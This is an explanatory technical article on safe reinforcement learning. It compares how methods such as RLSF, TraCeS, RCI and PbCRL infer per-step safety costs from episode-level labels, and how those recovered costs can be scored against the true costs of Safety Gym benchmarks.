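# Testing recovered per-state costs against the true constraints of safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

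## What is a recovered per-state cost, and why can a benchmark check it?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the total cost under a limit. A programmer usually writes the cost by hand, but a smaller group of methods infers the cost of each step using only coarse verdicts on many whole runs or parts of runs.

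A simulated robot earns reward for running fast laps around a circle. Two walls cut across the circle, one on each side, and the robot should stay between them. But it can pass through the walls, and it earns the most reward by doing so because the circle extends beyond them. A judge watches one run of 500 steps and says only that the run was unsafe. Perhaps 200 of the steps were outside the walls and 300 were between them. The judgment applies to the whole run, so a learning method has to work out which steps made it unsafe.

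The task is Circle, from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated environments. According to the suite's *Circle* page, the reward at each step is the robot's speed around the centre, divided by one plus its distance from the circle's line. The suite's code also contains the safety rule, which compares the robot's sideways position with the position of the walls. A researcher can therefore hide the rule, let a method infer one from verdicts, and compare the two. Outside a benchmark, there is often no such rule. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. The same deviation may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed cost on time spent outside the lane fits badly. An observer could still say whether the drive as a whole was acceptable.

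### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its position, its speed and what surrounds it), takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, normally a neural network, that picks actions from states. The older of the two main benchmark suites is Safety Gym, which OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score policies in that suite on this problem:

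$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full record of one episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The limit $d$, called the budget, is the total cost allowed per episode. We call $c_t$ the true cost when the benchmark's own code computes it. Other papers write the same problem with a discount factor that gives later steps less weight.

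The constraint applies to the average cost across episodes. If half of a policy's episodes cost 0 and the other half cost 50, the policy meets a budget of 25 exactly, but half of its episodes would fail if the same limit applied to each one.

A trajectory label is a judge's verdict on a whole episode. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) also uses segment labels, each a verdict on one contiguous stretch of an episode. Low and colleagues also allow checkpoint labels, which record at intervals whether the episode has broken the constraint so far. If the label at step 20 shows no violation and the one at step 40 does, the first violation happened from step 21 to step 40, but the labels don't show at which step.

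Blame assignment uses episode labels like these to work out which steps were bad. A method outputs a recovered cost, which is a function that assigns a cost to each step. If the budget is zero, a single bad step makes an episode unsafe. A "safe" label then means that all 500 steps of a Circle episode were fine, while an "unsafe" label means only that at least one was bad, which leaves $2^{500}-1$ possible patterns of blame. Methods narrow these down by comparing many episodes, since a position that appears in a safe episode cannot be at fault. With a budget above zero, even that inference fails, because a safe episode may contain some bad steps.

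### Training a policy against a cost

Nearly every study in this area trains its policies with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, improves a policy in small moves: it collects episodes, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update. On its own it ignores cost. The Lagrangian part subtracts a penalty whose size adjusts during training. Writing $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $J_r$ for average total reward and $J_c$ for average total cost, the algorithm solves

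$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big)$$

by moving $\theta$ uphill and $\lambda$ downhill. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost. While the policy runs over budget the price rises, and unsafe behaviour stops paying. Once the policy is under budget the price falls again, to zero at the lowest. A designer could fix the penalty in advance, but Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty. One that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and with one that is too large it may learn nothing.

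The method has a good record on these benchmarks when it has the true cost. Over the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget by 2.6% of the amount that plain PPO did, compared with 59% for a rival algorithm, constrained policy optimisation. But PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of plain PPO's return. It also needs careful tuning. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that a high learning rate for $\lambda$ makes training oscillate and a low one slows it down, and that a high starting value favours safe exploration but can keep the agent from completing its task.

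To train on a recovered cost, a researcher computes $J_c$ from it and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The multiplier $\lambda$ then responds to the recovered total, so if the recovered cost flags many harmless steps, $\lambda$ can keep rising even when the policy's true cost is within budget. A budget of zero, which Chirra and colleagues use for Circle and for the speed-limited tasks, makes this worse. The term $J_c - d$ can then never be negative, so the plain update never lowers $\lambda$, and any false alarm that the policy cannot avoid keeps raising it.

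### What the benchmarks' cost code computes

In Circle, the true cost is 1 whenever $|x|$, the robot's sideways distance from the centre, exceeds a limit, and 0 otherwise. Ji and colleagues leave the limit as a parameter of the environment. Chirra and colleagues set it to 0.7, with walls at $x = \pm 0.7$. The harder version of the task adds a second pair of walls. A method that recovers the cost doesn't observe $x$ directly, so it has to infer where the walls are from the robot's sensor readings. For the basic Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium, these are acceleration, velocity, rotation and a magnetometer reading, and Circle adds 16 simulated lidar values for the circle.

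Goal, Push and Button are Safety Gym tasks in which a robot moves across a cluttered floor. In Goal it drives to a series of target positions, in Push it moves a box to them, and in Button it presses whichever button is lit. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so a fixed map of dangerous places would not work. Most of the cost at the first constrained level comes from hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not. Button also penalises pressing the wrong button and touching gremlins, which are small moving objects. The second level is more crowded and adds costs for fragile vases in Goal and rigid pillars in Push. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, Goal's first level has eight hazards and a single vase, and hitting that vase adds no cost, so a method that learned to avoid all obstacles would be wrong to avoid the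 vase.

The third family is locomotion tasks, where simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page gives the limit as half the top speed an agent reaches after ordinary PPO training. Reward and cost therefore conflict directly, and an agent trained without the constraint spends nearly the whole episode above the limit.

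The table gives one example of each task. The last two columns show the total true cost per episode that Ji and colleagues measured with a budget of 25, first for plain PPO and then for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost available.

| Task (robot) | What the true cost penalises | Steps per episode | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, level 1 (Point) | Being outside the two walls | 500 | 202.5 | 23.3 |
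| Goal, level 1 (Point) | Entering a hazard | 1,000 | 48.2 | 37.6 |
| Push, level 1 (Point) | Entering a hazard | 1,000 | 57.8 | 33.2 |
| Button, level 1 (Point) | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | 1,000 | 151.4 | 33.0 |
| Velocity (HalfCheetah) | Exceeding the speed limit | 1,000 | 933.2 | 0.0 |

In Goal, Push and Button, PPO-Lagrangian finished above the cost budget of 25 even though it trained on the true cost. A policy trained this way, called the true-cost baseline, is the usual standard of comparison. If a policy trained on a recovered cost ends at 35 in Goal, it has exceeded the budget, but the cause may be the optimiser rather than the recovered cost.

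The budget of 25 is a convention that Ray and colleagues used throughout and Ji and colleagues kept. When each step has a cost of 0 or 1, it allows 25 unsafe steps, which is 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode or 5% of a 500-step Circle episode. Safety Gym supplies the cost of each step, but the system's designer chooses the budget. Chirra and colleagues chose 40 for Goal and 35 for Push, so an episode with 30 unsafe steps would exceed the usual budget but stay within theirs.

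The true cost differs between benchmarks. Safety Gym's default cost is 1 for any unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, while Safety-Gymnasium's object documentation describes a hazard cost that grows as the robot moves deeper into the circle. A method that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot match the second kind of cost exactly, and under that cost, a budget of 25 does not correspond to 25 unsafe steps. Totals from different experiments can also be hard to compare. Ji and colleagues list a cost of 828.5 for a four-legged robot on Circle. At a cost of 1 per step, a 500-step episode can total at most 500, so those episodes must have run longer or used another scale.

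### Hiding the cost and bringing it back

The studies that test recovered costs share one design. The current policy runs some episodes in the simulator, which computes the true cost at every step. A scripted labeller then uses those costs to assign one safe-or-unsafe label to each episode, segment or checkpoint, by a rule that differs between studies. The learning method fits a recovered cost from the states, actions and labels, without the true costs. PPO-Lagrangian or a similar algorithm then updates the policy, using the recovered cost as its constraint. The updated policy reaches new states, so the cycle repeats. At the end, the researcher uses the true cost to score the result.

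Safety Gym returns the cost separately from the reward, in a side channel of extra information, so researchers can hide it from the learner without modifying the simulator. Ray and colleagues recommended this kind of use in their original paper, to test whether agents can learn safety requirements that nobody has written down for them. Chirra and colleagues give their method the budget, whereas Low and colleagues withhold it along with the cost. In both studies the script takes the place of a person, without a person's fatigue or changes of mind.

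A recovered cost can reproduce every trajectory label without matching the true cost at each step. Suppose again that the budget on Circle is zero, and that a cost flags only a narrow strip just outside each wall. If the robot starts between the walls and cannot cross the strip in one step, every episode that goes outside is flagged, so the trajectory labels are the same as under the true cost. But the two costs differ at every position beyond the strip. With a positive budget, doubling both the cost and the budget also leaves every label unchanged. Low and colleagues accordingly present their learned values as surrogates for controlling a policy and do not claim to have identified the hidden cost. A poor match on individual steps can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the labels did not contain enough information to identify the true cost.

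Researchers use the returned true cost for three measurements. Per-state accuracy measures how well the recovered cost matches the true cost on individual steps; on Circle, a good recovered cost marks $x = 0.8$ as unsafe and $x = 0.6$ as safe. The violation rate is the share of steps or episodes in which the trained policy breaks the true constraint; Chirra and colleagues count steps. Conservatism is the reward a policy loses because the recovered cost forbids safe behaviour. For example, if a method places the walls at 0.5, the robot runs a tighter loop than the true-cost baseline and earns less reward.

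## How do the methods turn a coarse label into a cost for each state?

A robot on Circle runs a 500-step episode under a cost budget of 25. It is outside the walls from steps 101 to 110 and 301 to 330, so the true cost is 40. Four recent methods would each get a different report of this episode from the labeller.

In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), by Chirra and colleagues, the labeller marks a segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. TraCeS, by Low and colleagues, uses checkpoint labels based on the budget. RCI, from Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues' *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), uses a stop signal at the first unsafe step. PbCRL, from Li, Ruan and Geng's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), uses comparisons between pairs of episodes, along with a flag for each episode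 that is within budget.

| Method | What the labeller reports | Circle episode with cost 40 | Same episode without the second excursion (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Whether a segment (here the whole episode) contains any unsafe state | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| TraCeS | At each checkpoint, whether the total cost so far exceeds the budget | Not violated at step 300, violated from step 320 on | Not violated at any checkpoint |
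| RCI | The first unsafe step, where the episode ends | Stop at step 101 | Stop at step 101 |
| PbCRL | Which of two episodes is safer, and whether each is within budget | Unsafe | Safe |

The methods treat mild violations differently. If an agent spends ten steps outside the walls, RLSF counts the episode as unsafe and RCI ends it, while TraCeS and PbCRL treat it as acceptable because it stays within the budget. The methods would therefore learn different costs from identical behaviour even if each worked perfectly.

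### Every step inherits its segment's label

RLSF's labeller watches a full episode and labels each segment of $k$ steps unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expected people to apply this rule more consistently than one based on the number of unsafe states. They set $k$ to the full episode on Circle and the speed-limited tasks, and to 1 on Goal, Push and their driving tasks. The obstacles in Goal and Push are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so a long segment's label reveals little about which states were unsafe. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy is so unsafe that every long segment would contain a violation. With $k=1$, each label applies to a single state, so the method doesn't have to infer which states in a segment were unsafe.

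The learner is a neural network that estimates $p(s,a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the network's probability for the segment is the product of its $p$ values. The standard way to train such a network is to make the observed labels as likely as possible, which for an unsafe segment means maximising $\log\big(1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\big)$. The product shrinks towards zero as segments get longer. For example, if an untrained network assigns every step a probability of 0.5, its probability for a 500-step episode is about $3\times10^{-151}$. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss, the gradients used to adjust the network quickly vanished or exploded.

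They therefore replaced $1-\prod_t p$ with $\prod_t (1-p)$. The result is a surrogate loss, in which $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and 0 for an unsafe one:

$$L^{\text{sur}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\sum_{t}\log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\sum_{t}\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Both sums now run over single steps, so training amounts to copying each segment's label onto all its steps and fitting an ordinary classifier. The surrogate is never smaller than the original loss and can be much larger. For an unsafe segment whose three steps have $p$ values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the original loss is about 0.01, because one bad step is enough to explain the label. The surrogate loss is about 9.2, because the two steps that look safe count as errors.

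For one state and action, let $d_g$ be how often the pair occurs in segments with a safe label, and $d_b$ how often it occurs in segments with an unsafe label. The pair's share of the loss is $-[d_g\log p + d_b\log(1-p)]$, which is smallest at

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)} .$$

RLSF gives the pair a recovered cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A pair that occurs 30 times under safe labels and 70 times under unsafe ones has $p^*=0.3$ and gets a cost of 1.

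Chirra and colleagues prove that this recovered cost can err only upwards. A truly unsafe state makes every segment around it unsafe, so its $d_g$ is zero, its $p^*$ is zero, and it gets a cost of 1. A safe state gets either 0, which is right, or 1, which is too high. Leaving out discounting, and writing $\hat c$ for the recovered cost and $c$ for the true one, the gap for any policy $\pi$ is the expected number of safe steps at which $d_b$ exceeds $d_g$:

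$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \hat c(s_t,a_t)-\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t:\,c(s_t,a_t)=0}\mathbb{1}\big[d_b(s_t,a_t)>d_g(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

It follows that a policy within budget on the recovered cost is also within budget on the true cost.

The proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state-action pair, because $p^*$ has no value for a pair that never occurs, and that the labels contain no errors. It also assumes that the exact optimum is reached for each pair separately. A real network shares its parameters across states, so learning that one side of a wall is safe may lead it to predict that the other side is safe too. Finally, the network's input must determine whether the state is unsafe. If two positions on either side of a wall gave the same sensor readings, any cost computed from those readings would be the same for both.

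The condition about label errors can be relaxed if the errors are random. If a labeller flips each verdict with a fixed probability below one half, unsafe states still occur mostly under unsafe labels, and with enough data RLSF still gives them a cost of 1. A labeller who consistently overlooks one kind of violation causes a bigger problem, because the states involved are then labelled safe.

The size of the overestimate depends on segment length. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability 0.02, independently of the others. A 35-step segment contains at least one unsafe step with probability $1-0.98^{35}\approx 0.507$, so more than half of all segments are unsafe. A safe step gets an unsafe label slightly less often, with probability 0.497, because only the other 34 steps can make its segment unsafe. In segments of 36 steps or longer, safe steps occur more often under unsafe labels than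 under safe ones, and RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to every state, including states that have nothing to do with the violations. Chirra and colleagues expect both more data and shorter segments to reduce this kind of error, but here only shorter segments would, because more data would not change how often safe steps get unsafe labels. In a 500-step episode, a safe step would get a safe label about once in 24,000 times.

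Whole-episode labels can still work on Circle because real violations come in clusters. A robot that has learned to stay between the walls produces entirely safe episodes, so every position in them is labelled safe. The remaining error should lie close to the walls. Suppose 60% of the labelled visits to $x=0.65$ occur in episodes that also cross a wall at 0.7, compared with 40% of the visits to $x=0.2$. Both positions are safe, but RLSF would classify $x=0.65$ as unsafe and $x=0.2$ as safe, and the recovered walls would be too close to the centre.

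The choice of episodes to label also affects the counts. To reduce labelling effort, RLSF shows the labeller only episodes with enough novel states, whose short binary codes do not yet appear in the labelled data. Once a policy mostly repeats familiar safe laps, the labeller stops seeing them, so they no longer add to $d_g$. Chirra and colleagues describe a related feedback loop. If the recovered cost wrongly marks a region as unsafe, the policy avoids it and never gathers the labels that would correct the mistake. The policy does visit regions wrongly marked as safe, so labels correct those mistakes.

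### Splitting one probability across the steps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024), the forerunner of TraCeS, models the probability that a trajectory is safe as a product of per-step probabilities, the kind of product that RLSF abandons. Low and Kumar trained a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the episode from step to step, to output the log-probability of being safe at each step. These values sum to the log-probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so a single very negative value is enough to explain an unsafe label. For training data, they used a script to label about 400,000 trajectories per task from an agent that had learned without any constraint.

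The running summary was necessary because the safety rules in that study depended on the past. In one task, a simulated walker's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit. In another, a robot could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. A cost that depends only on the current state and action cannot express either rule unless the state includes the relevant history.

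TraCeS applies this approach to labels based on a budget. The verdict on the first part of an episode is "not yet violated" while the total cost is within the budget, and once the verdict has changed it cannot change back. On Circle and the locomotion tasks, a script gives one verdict every 20 steps, which makes 25 for a Circle episode. Low and colleagues write the predicted probability that there has been no violation by step $t$ as a product of per-step factors:

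$$\hat P_{0:t}=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\hat P_k^{\Delta},\qquad \hat P_k^{\Delta}=\frac{\hat P_{0:k}}{\hat P_{0:k-1}}\in[0,1],\qquad \hat P_{0:-1}=1 .$$

No factor exceeds 1, so the probability cannot rise as the episode goes on. Training fits the whole product to the labels directly, with no surrogate loss. To keep long products numerically stable, the method adds the factors' logarithms and keeps each one at $-7$ or above.

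The recovered cost of a step is $\hat c_t=-\log\hat P_t^{\Delta}$. If a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.19, the factor $\hat P_t^{\Delta}$ is 0.2 and the cost is 1.61. If the next step multiplies the probability by 0.98, its cost is only 0.02, even if the robot is just as far outside the wall as before. A step inside an unsafe episode can also get a cost close to zero if similar steps are common in acceptable episodes. RLSF has no comparable way to assign the cost to one step and so lower the cost of the others in its segment.

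Because of this construction, a perfect fit to the labels would look like poor blame assignment. The Circle episode has 40 unsafe steps, but its status changes only once, at step 316, when the total passes 25. A network that always predicted the status correctly would put a large cost on step 316 and none on the other 39. In practice, the labels for that episode only place the change within steps 301 to 320, and the network has to narrow down the step by comparing episodes. A less certain network would also put some cost on earlier unsafe steps, as its predicted chance of a violation rises.

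In TraCeS, the cost of a state depends on how the robot got there. Low and colleagues therefore also give the network's running summary to the policy and to the part of the algorithm that predicts future cost, since neither could otherwise anticipate the cost of an action. A single map could show the cost RLSF assigns to each position on Circle. TraCeS can assign different costs to the same position, so comparing its costs with the true cost requires whole episodes.

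TraCeS also needs a limit for its recovered cost, and it cannot use the benchmark's budget, which it does not know. Low and colleagues instead require that at least a share $\alpha$ of episodes be acceptable, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.9. This limits how many episodes go over budget, whereas the benchmark's constraint limits the average cost. They turn the requirement into a sum over steps with Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

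$$\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t \hat P_t^{\Delta}\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log\hat P_t^{\Delta}\Big]\;\ge\;\log\alpha .$$

The first inequality always holds, and training enforces the second, which caps the average recovered cost per episode at $-\log 0.9\approx 0.105$. This is stricter than the original requirement. Suppose 10% of episodes get a probability of 0.01 and the rest get 1. The average probability is 0.901, which satisfies the original requirement, but the average recovered cost is about 0.46, more than four times the limit. The limit would allow only about 2% of episodes to get a probability of 0.01. The method is therefore cautious, as long as the network is right about which episodes violate the constraint.

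Low and colleagues compare TraCeS with a simpler design of their own, the Cost-Threshold baseline. A network without memory outputs a non-negative cost $\hat c(s,a)$ for each step, and training also fits a budget $\hat b$. The predicted probability of no violation is

$$\sigma\Big(\hat b-\sum_t \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. The script produces its labels in much the same way, by comparing a sum of costs with a limit. In principle, the baseline could therefore recover all 40 unsafe steps of the Circle episode, which TraCeS has no reason to do. Its weakness is that a constant added to both the total and the budget cancels out, so the labels cannot settle either one.

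The study also trained RLSF on checkpoint labels, for which the proof that RLSF can only overestimate does not hold. In the Circle episode, the unsafe steps from 101 to 110 are labelled "not yet violated" because the total is still within budget, so their $d_g$ is no longer zero. The safe steps after step 330 are labelled "violated" because a violation is permanent. With such labels RLSF can underestimate as well as overestimate, so its results in that study do not test the method under its own labelling rule.

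### Working backwards from a stop

Gelo and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. They use two environments, neither from Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium. In one, a car drives in highway traffic, and coming within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle is unsafe. In the other, a robot arm reaches for a target and must avoid a spherical hazard. They generated 5,000 episodes for each environment. If an episode contains an unsafe step, a script removes everything after the first one, as if a supervisor had halted the robot. The episode's total cost $C$ is 1 if it was stopped this way and 0 otherwise.

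A stop label gives more information about timing than the other labels do. It identifies one unsafe step exactly and shows that all the earlier steps were safe under the rule. RCI also assigns some cost to the steps that led up to the violation. Gelo and colleagues do this because, when only the last step of an unsafe episode has a nonzero cost, the part of the algorithm that predicts future cost has very few examples from which to learn that an earlier state was dangerous.

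The technique comes from RUDDER, a method for spreading a delayed reward over the steps that earned it. A recurrent network predicts the episode's total cost from its first $t$ steps. If $\hat C_t$ is that prediction, with $\hat C_{-1}=0$, the recovered cost is the change in the prediction, plus a correction at the final step $T$:

$$\hat c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}\quad(t<T),\qquad \hat c_T=\hat C_T-\hat C_{T-1}+\big(C-\hat C_T\big).$$

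The table works this through for two invented four-step episodes.

| Episode | Quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at step 4 | Prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | |
| | Recovered cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Safe | Prediction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| | Recovered cost | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

The predictions cancel in the sum, so the recovered total equals $C$ however inaccurate they are. Gelo and colleagues use this equality to prove that the redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. The correction guarantees the total but not how it is divided among the steps. If the network always predicted 0, the entire cost would fall on the last step, and RCI would return the original stop label.

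RCI's costs should, by design, match the true cost poorly when compared step by step. In the stopped episode, the third step is safe under the benchmark's rule but gets a cost of 0.30, and the violating step gets 0.60 instead of 1. In the safe episode, a step that lowers the predicted risk gets a negative cost, which neither RLSF nor TraCeS can produce. RCI also can't measure how long a violation lasts. Forty steps outside the walls count as one stop, the same as a single step outside, so a limit on the average of $C$ is a limit on the share of episodes with any violation.

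A second kind of error comes from the data. Gelo and colleagues note that the predictions reflect statistical associations and may identify risky situations but not the action that caused the harm. If most of the recorded near-collisions happened in dense traffic, entering dense traffic would raise the prediction and be assigned a cost, whatever the driver did next. One of their comparison methods, a classifier they name Hazard, is closer to RLSF. It adds the probability that a state and action occur in any unsafe episode to the probability that they are the stopping point.

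### Comparing episodes in pairs

PbCRL's cost network has no memory. It gives each state and action a recovered cost $\hat c(s,a)$, and $\hat C(\tau)$ is the discounted sum over an episode $\tau$. All the labels concern whole episodes. On the robotics tasks, a script compares two episodes by their true costs, and Li and colleagues describe its choice with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving a ranking from paired comparisons. The probability that $\tau_1$ wins against $\tau_2$ is

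$$\hat P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big).$$

If the recovered totals are 1 and 3, the first episode has a 0.88 probability of winning the comparison under the model. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 101 and 103 would fit the comparison equally well.

The safe flag sets the zero point of the recovered costs. Li and colleagues treat the flag as a comparison between the episode $\tau$ and an imaginary episode that lies exactly on the budget and has a recovered total of 0. The probability that $\tau$ is safe is then $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$. A safe episode must have a total below 0, so some of its steps must have negative costs. In RLSF, the correct cost for a safe step is 0, but here a safe step would get exactly 0 only by coincidence.

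The constraint applies to the average cost, which the recovered costs can get wrong even if they rank and flag episodes correctly. Li and colleagues argue that true safety costs have a heavy tail, meaning that a few episodes have far higher costs than the rest, because one violation often leads to others. The Bradley-Terry model tends to compress these extremes. Once an unsafe episode has a recovered total of 4, the model gives it a 98% probability of being unsafe, so training on the flag barely raises the total further, even if the true cost is much higher.

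Suppose a policy produces ten episodes under a budget of 25. Seven have a cost of 10 each and three have a cost of 100 each, so the average is 37 and the policy violates the constraint. If the recovered totals are $-2$ for each of the seven and 4 for each of the three, they flag every episode correctly and rank every high-cost episode above every low-cost one. But the recovered totals average $-0.2$, so the policy appears safe.

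To counter this, Li and colleagues add a dead zone of width $\delta$ above the threshold. Unsafe episodes must now clear $\delta$ instead of 0. With $\epsilon=1$ for a safe episode and $\epsilon=0$ for an unsafe one, the loss for the flags becomes

$$L_{\text{safe}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\epsilon\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\Big].$$

If a dead zone of 1 raises the three high-cost episodes from 4 to 5, the average recovered total rises to 0.1, and the policy correctly counts as unsafe.

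Compression can also cause the opposite mistake. If five episodes cost 0 and five cost 30, the true average is 15, well within the budget, but if the two groups are given totals of $-2$ and 4, the average is 1. The argument that the Bradley-Terry model underestimates cost therefore depends on the heavy tail. On a task without one, the dead zone would make an overestimate worse.

Li and colleagues prove that, given the same starting values and learning rate, the dead zone raises the recovered total of every unsafe episode at every point in training. The proof assumes that training can adjust each total independently, and considers only the loss for the flags. It establishes that the totals rise, but the right size of the increase depends on $\delta$. They fix $\delta$, typically at 1, while training on 18,000 queries collected in advance. During policy training, they use 2,000 further queries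 and adjust $\delta$ so that the share of episodes with positive totals matches the share that the labeller flags as unsafe. This calibrates how many episodes count as violations, but calibrates the size of their totals only indirectly.

A further term in the loss rewards variance among the recovered totals, since a nearly flat cost gives the policy little to learn from. None of the three terms refers to individual steps. PbCRL can assign cost to particular steps only because one network has to give the same state and action the same cost in every episode. If two kinds of step always occur together in fixed proportion, the labels cannot show which one is responsible, and the network can split the cost between them in any way that keeps the totals the same.

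## How is accuracy measured state by state?

A researcher who has the true cost can list it next to the recovered cost for every step of an episode and count how often the two agree. If both costs are 0 or 1, as they are for RLSF on Circle, each step falls into one of four groups. A hit is an unsafe step that the recovered cost flags, and a miss is an unsafe step that it leaves unflagged. A false alarm is a safe step with a flag. The remaining steps are safe and have no flag. With $H$, $M$, $F$ and $S$ for the four counts, the usual measures are

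$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{H+S}{H+M+F+S},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{H}{H+F},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{H}{H+M},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{F}{F+S}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all steps on which the recovered and true costs agree. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe steps that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe steps that are flagged.

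### Why accuracy misleads when violations are rare

A policy that keeps to its budget has few unsafe steps, so a model can be very accurate by labeling every step safe. Suppose every episode of a policy has 1,000 steps, of which 20 are unsafe, and the budget is 25 unsafe steps, so the policy is safe. Model A flags no steps as unsafe, model B flags the 20 unsafe steps and 30 safe ones, and model C flags 20 steps that are all safe. A second policy has 40 unsafe steps per episode and exceeds the budget. For this policy, A again flags nothing, B flags all 40 unsafe steps and 30 safe ones, and C flags 20 safe steps.

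| True cost | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Estimated cost | Verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 98% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0 | Safe (right) |
| 20 | B | 97% | 40% | 100% | 3.1% | 50 | Unsafe (wrong) |
| 20 | C | 96% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 20 | Safe (right) |
| 40 | A | 96% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0 | Safe (wrong) |
| 40 | B | 97% | 57% | 100% | 3.1% | 70 | Unsafe (right) |
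| 40 | C | 94% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 20 | Safe (wrong) |

On the safe policy, A has the highest accuracy although it has learned nothing. B finds every violation, but its false alarms raise the estimated cost from 20 to 50, so it rejects a policy that is within budget. C gets the total right, but every flag is in the wrong place. On the reckless policy, A is still 96% accurate, but it accepts the policy. Li and colleagues call this a Type II error, meaning that the model treats a violated constraint as satisfied. C makes the same error, so its correct total on the safe policy was a coincidence.

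Accuracy falls as the sum of false alarms and misses, $F+M$, rises. The estimated cost differs from the true cost by $F-M$, so the two kinds of error offset each other. C can therefore be the least accurate model on the safe policy and still give the closest estimate of the total cost.

Keeping the estimated cost within the budget also requires accuracy well above 97%. On the safe policy, a model that catches every unsafe step can raise only five false alarms before the estimated cost passes 25, so its false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.5% and its accuracy must be at least 99.5%. At B's false-alarm rate of 3.1%, even an episode with no unsafe steps would have an estimated cost of about 31.

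The accuracy of a model that flags nothing also changes as the policy improves. On Circle, Ji and colleagues measured average costs of 202.5 for plain PPO and 23.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. Model A, which flags nothing, would be about 60% accurate on the PPO episodes and 95% accurate on the PPO-Lagrangian ones. A model with 90% accuracy would therefore be much better than model A on the PPO episodes but worse on the PPO-Lagrangian ones.

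The false-alarm rate has the same weakness when used alone, since A's rate is zero. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), which infers constraints from recorded behaviour instead of safety labels, pairs the false-alarm rate with a measure of how far the model is from that behaviour. A model that flagged nothing would do badly on this measure if the constraints had shaped the recorded behaviour.

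TraCeS, RCI and PbCRL output graded costs, so a researcher must choose a cut-off to count hits and false alarms. Rank correlation avoids this by comparing the order of the steps by recovered cost with their order by true cost. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. When the true cost is only 0 or 1, most steps tie, and a related measure is easier to interpret. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe step has a higher recovered cost than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as one half. On the safe policy, this probability is 0.5 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.49 for C.

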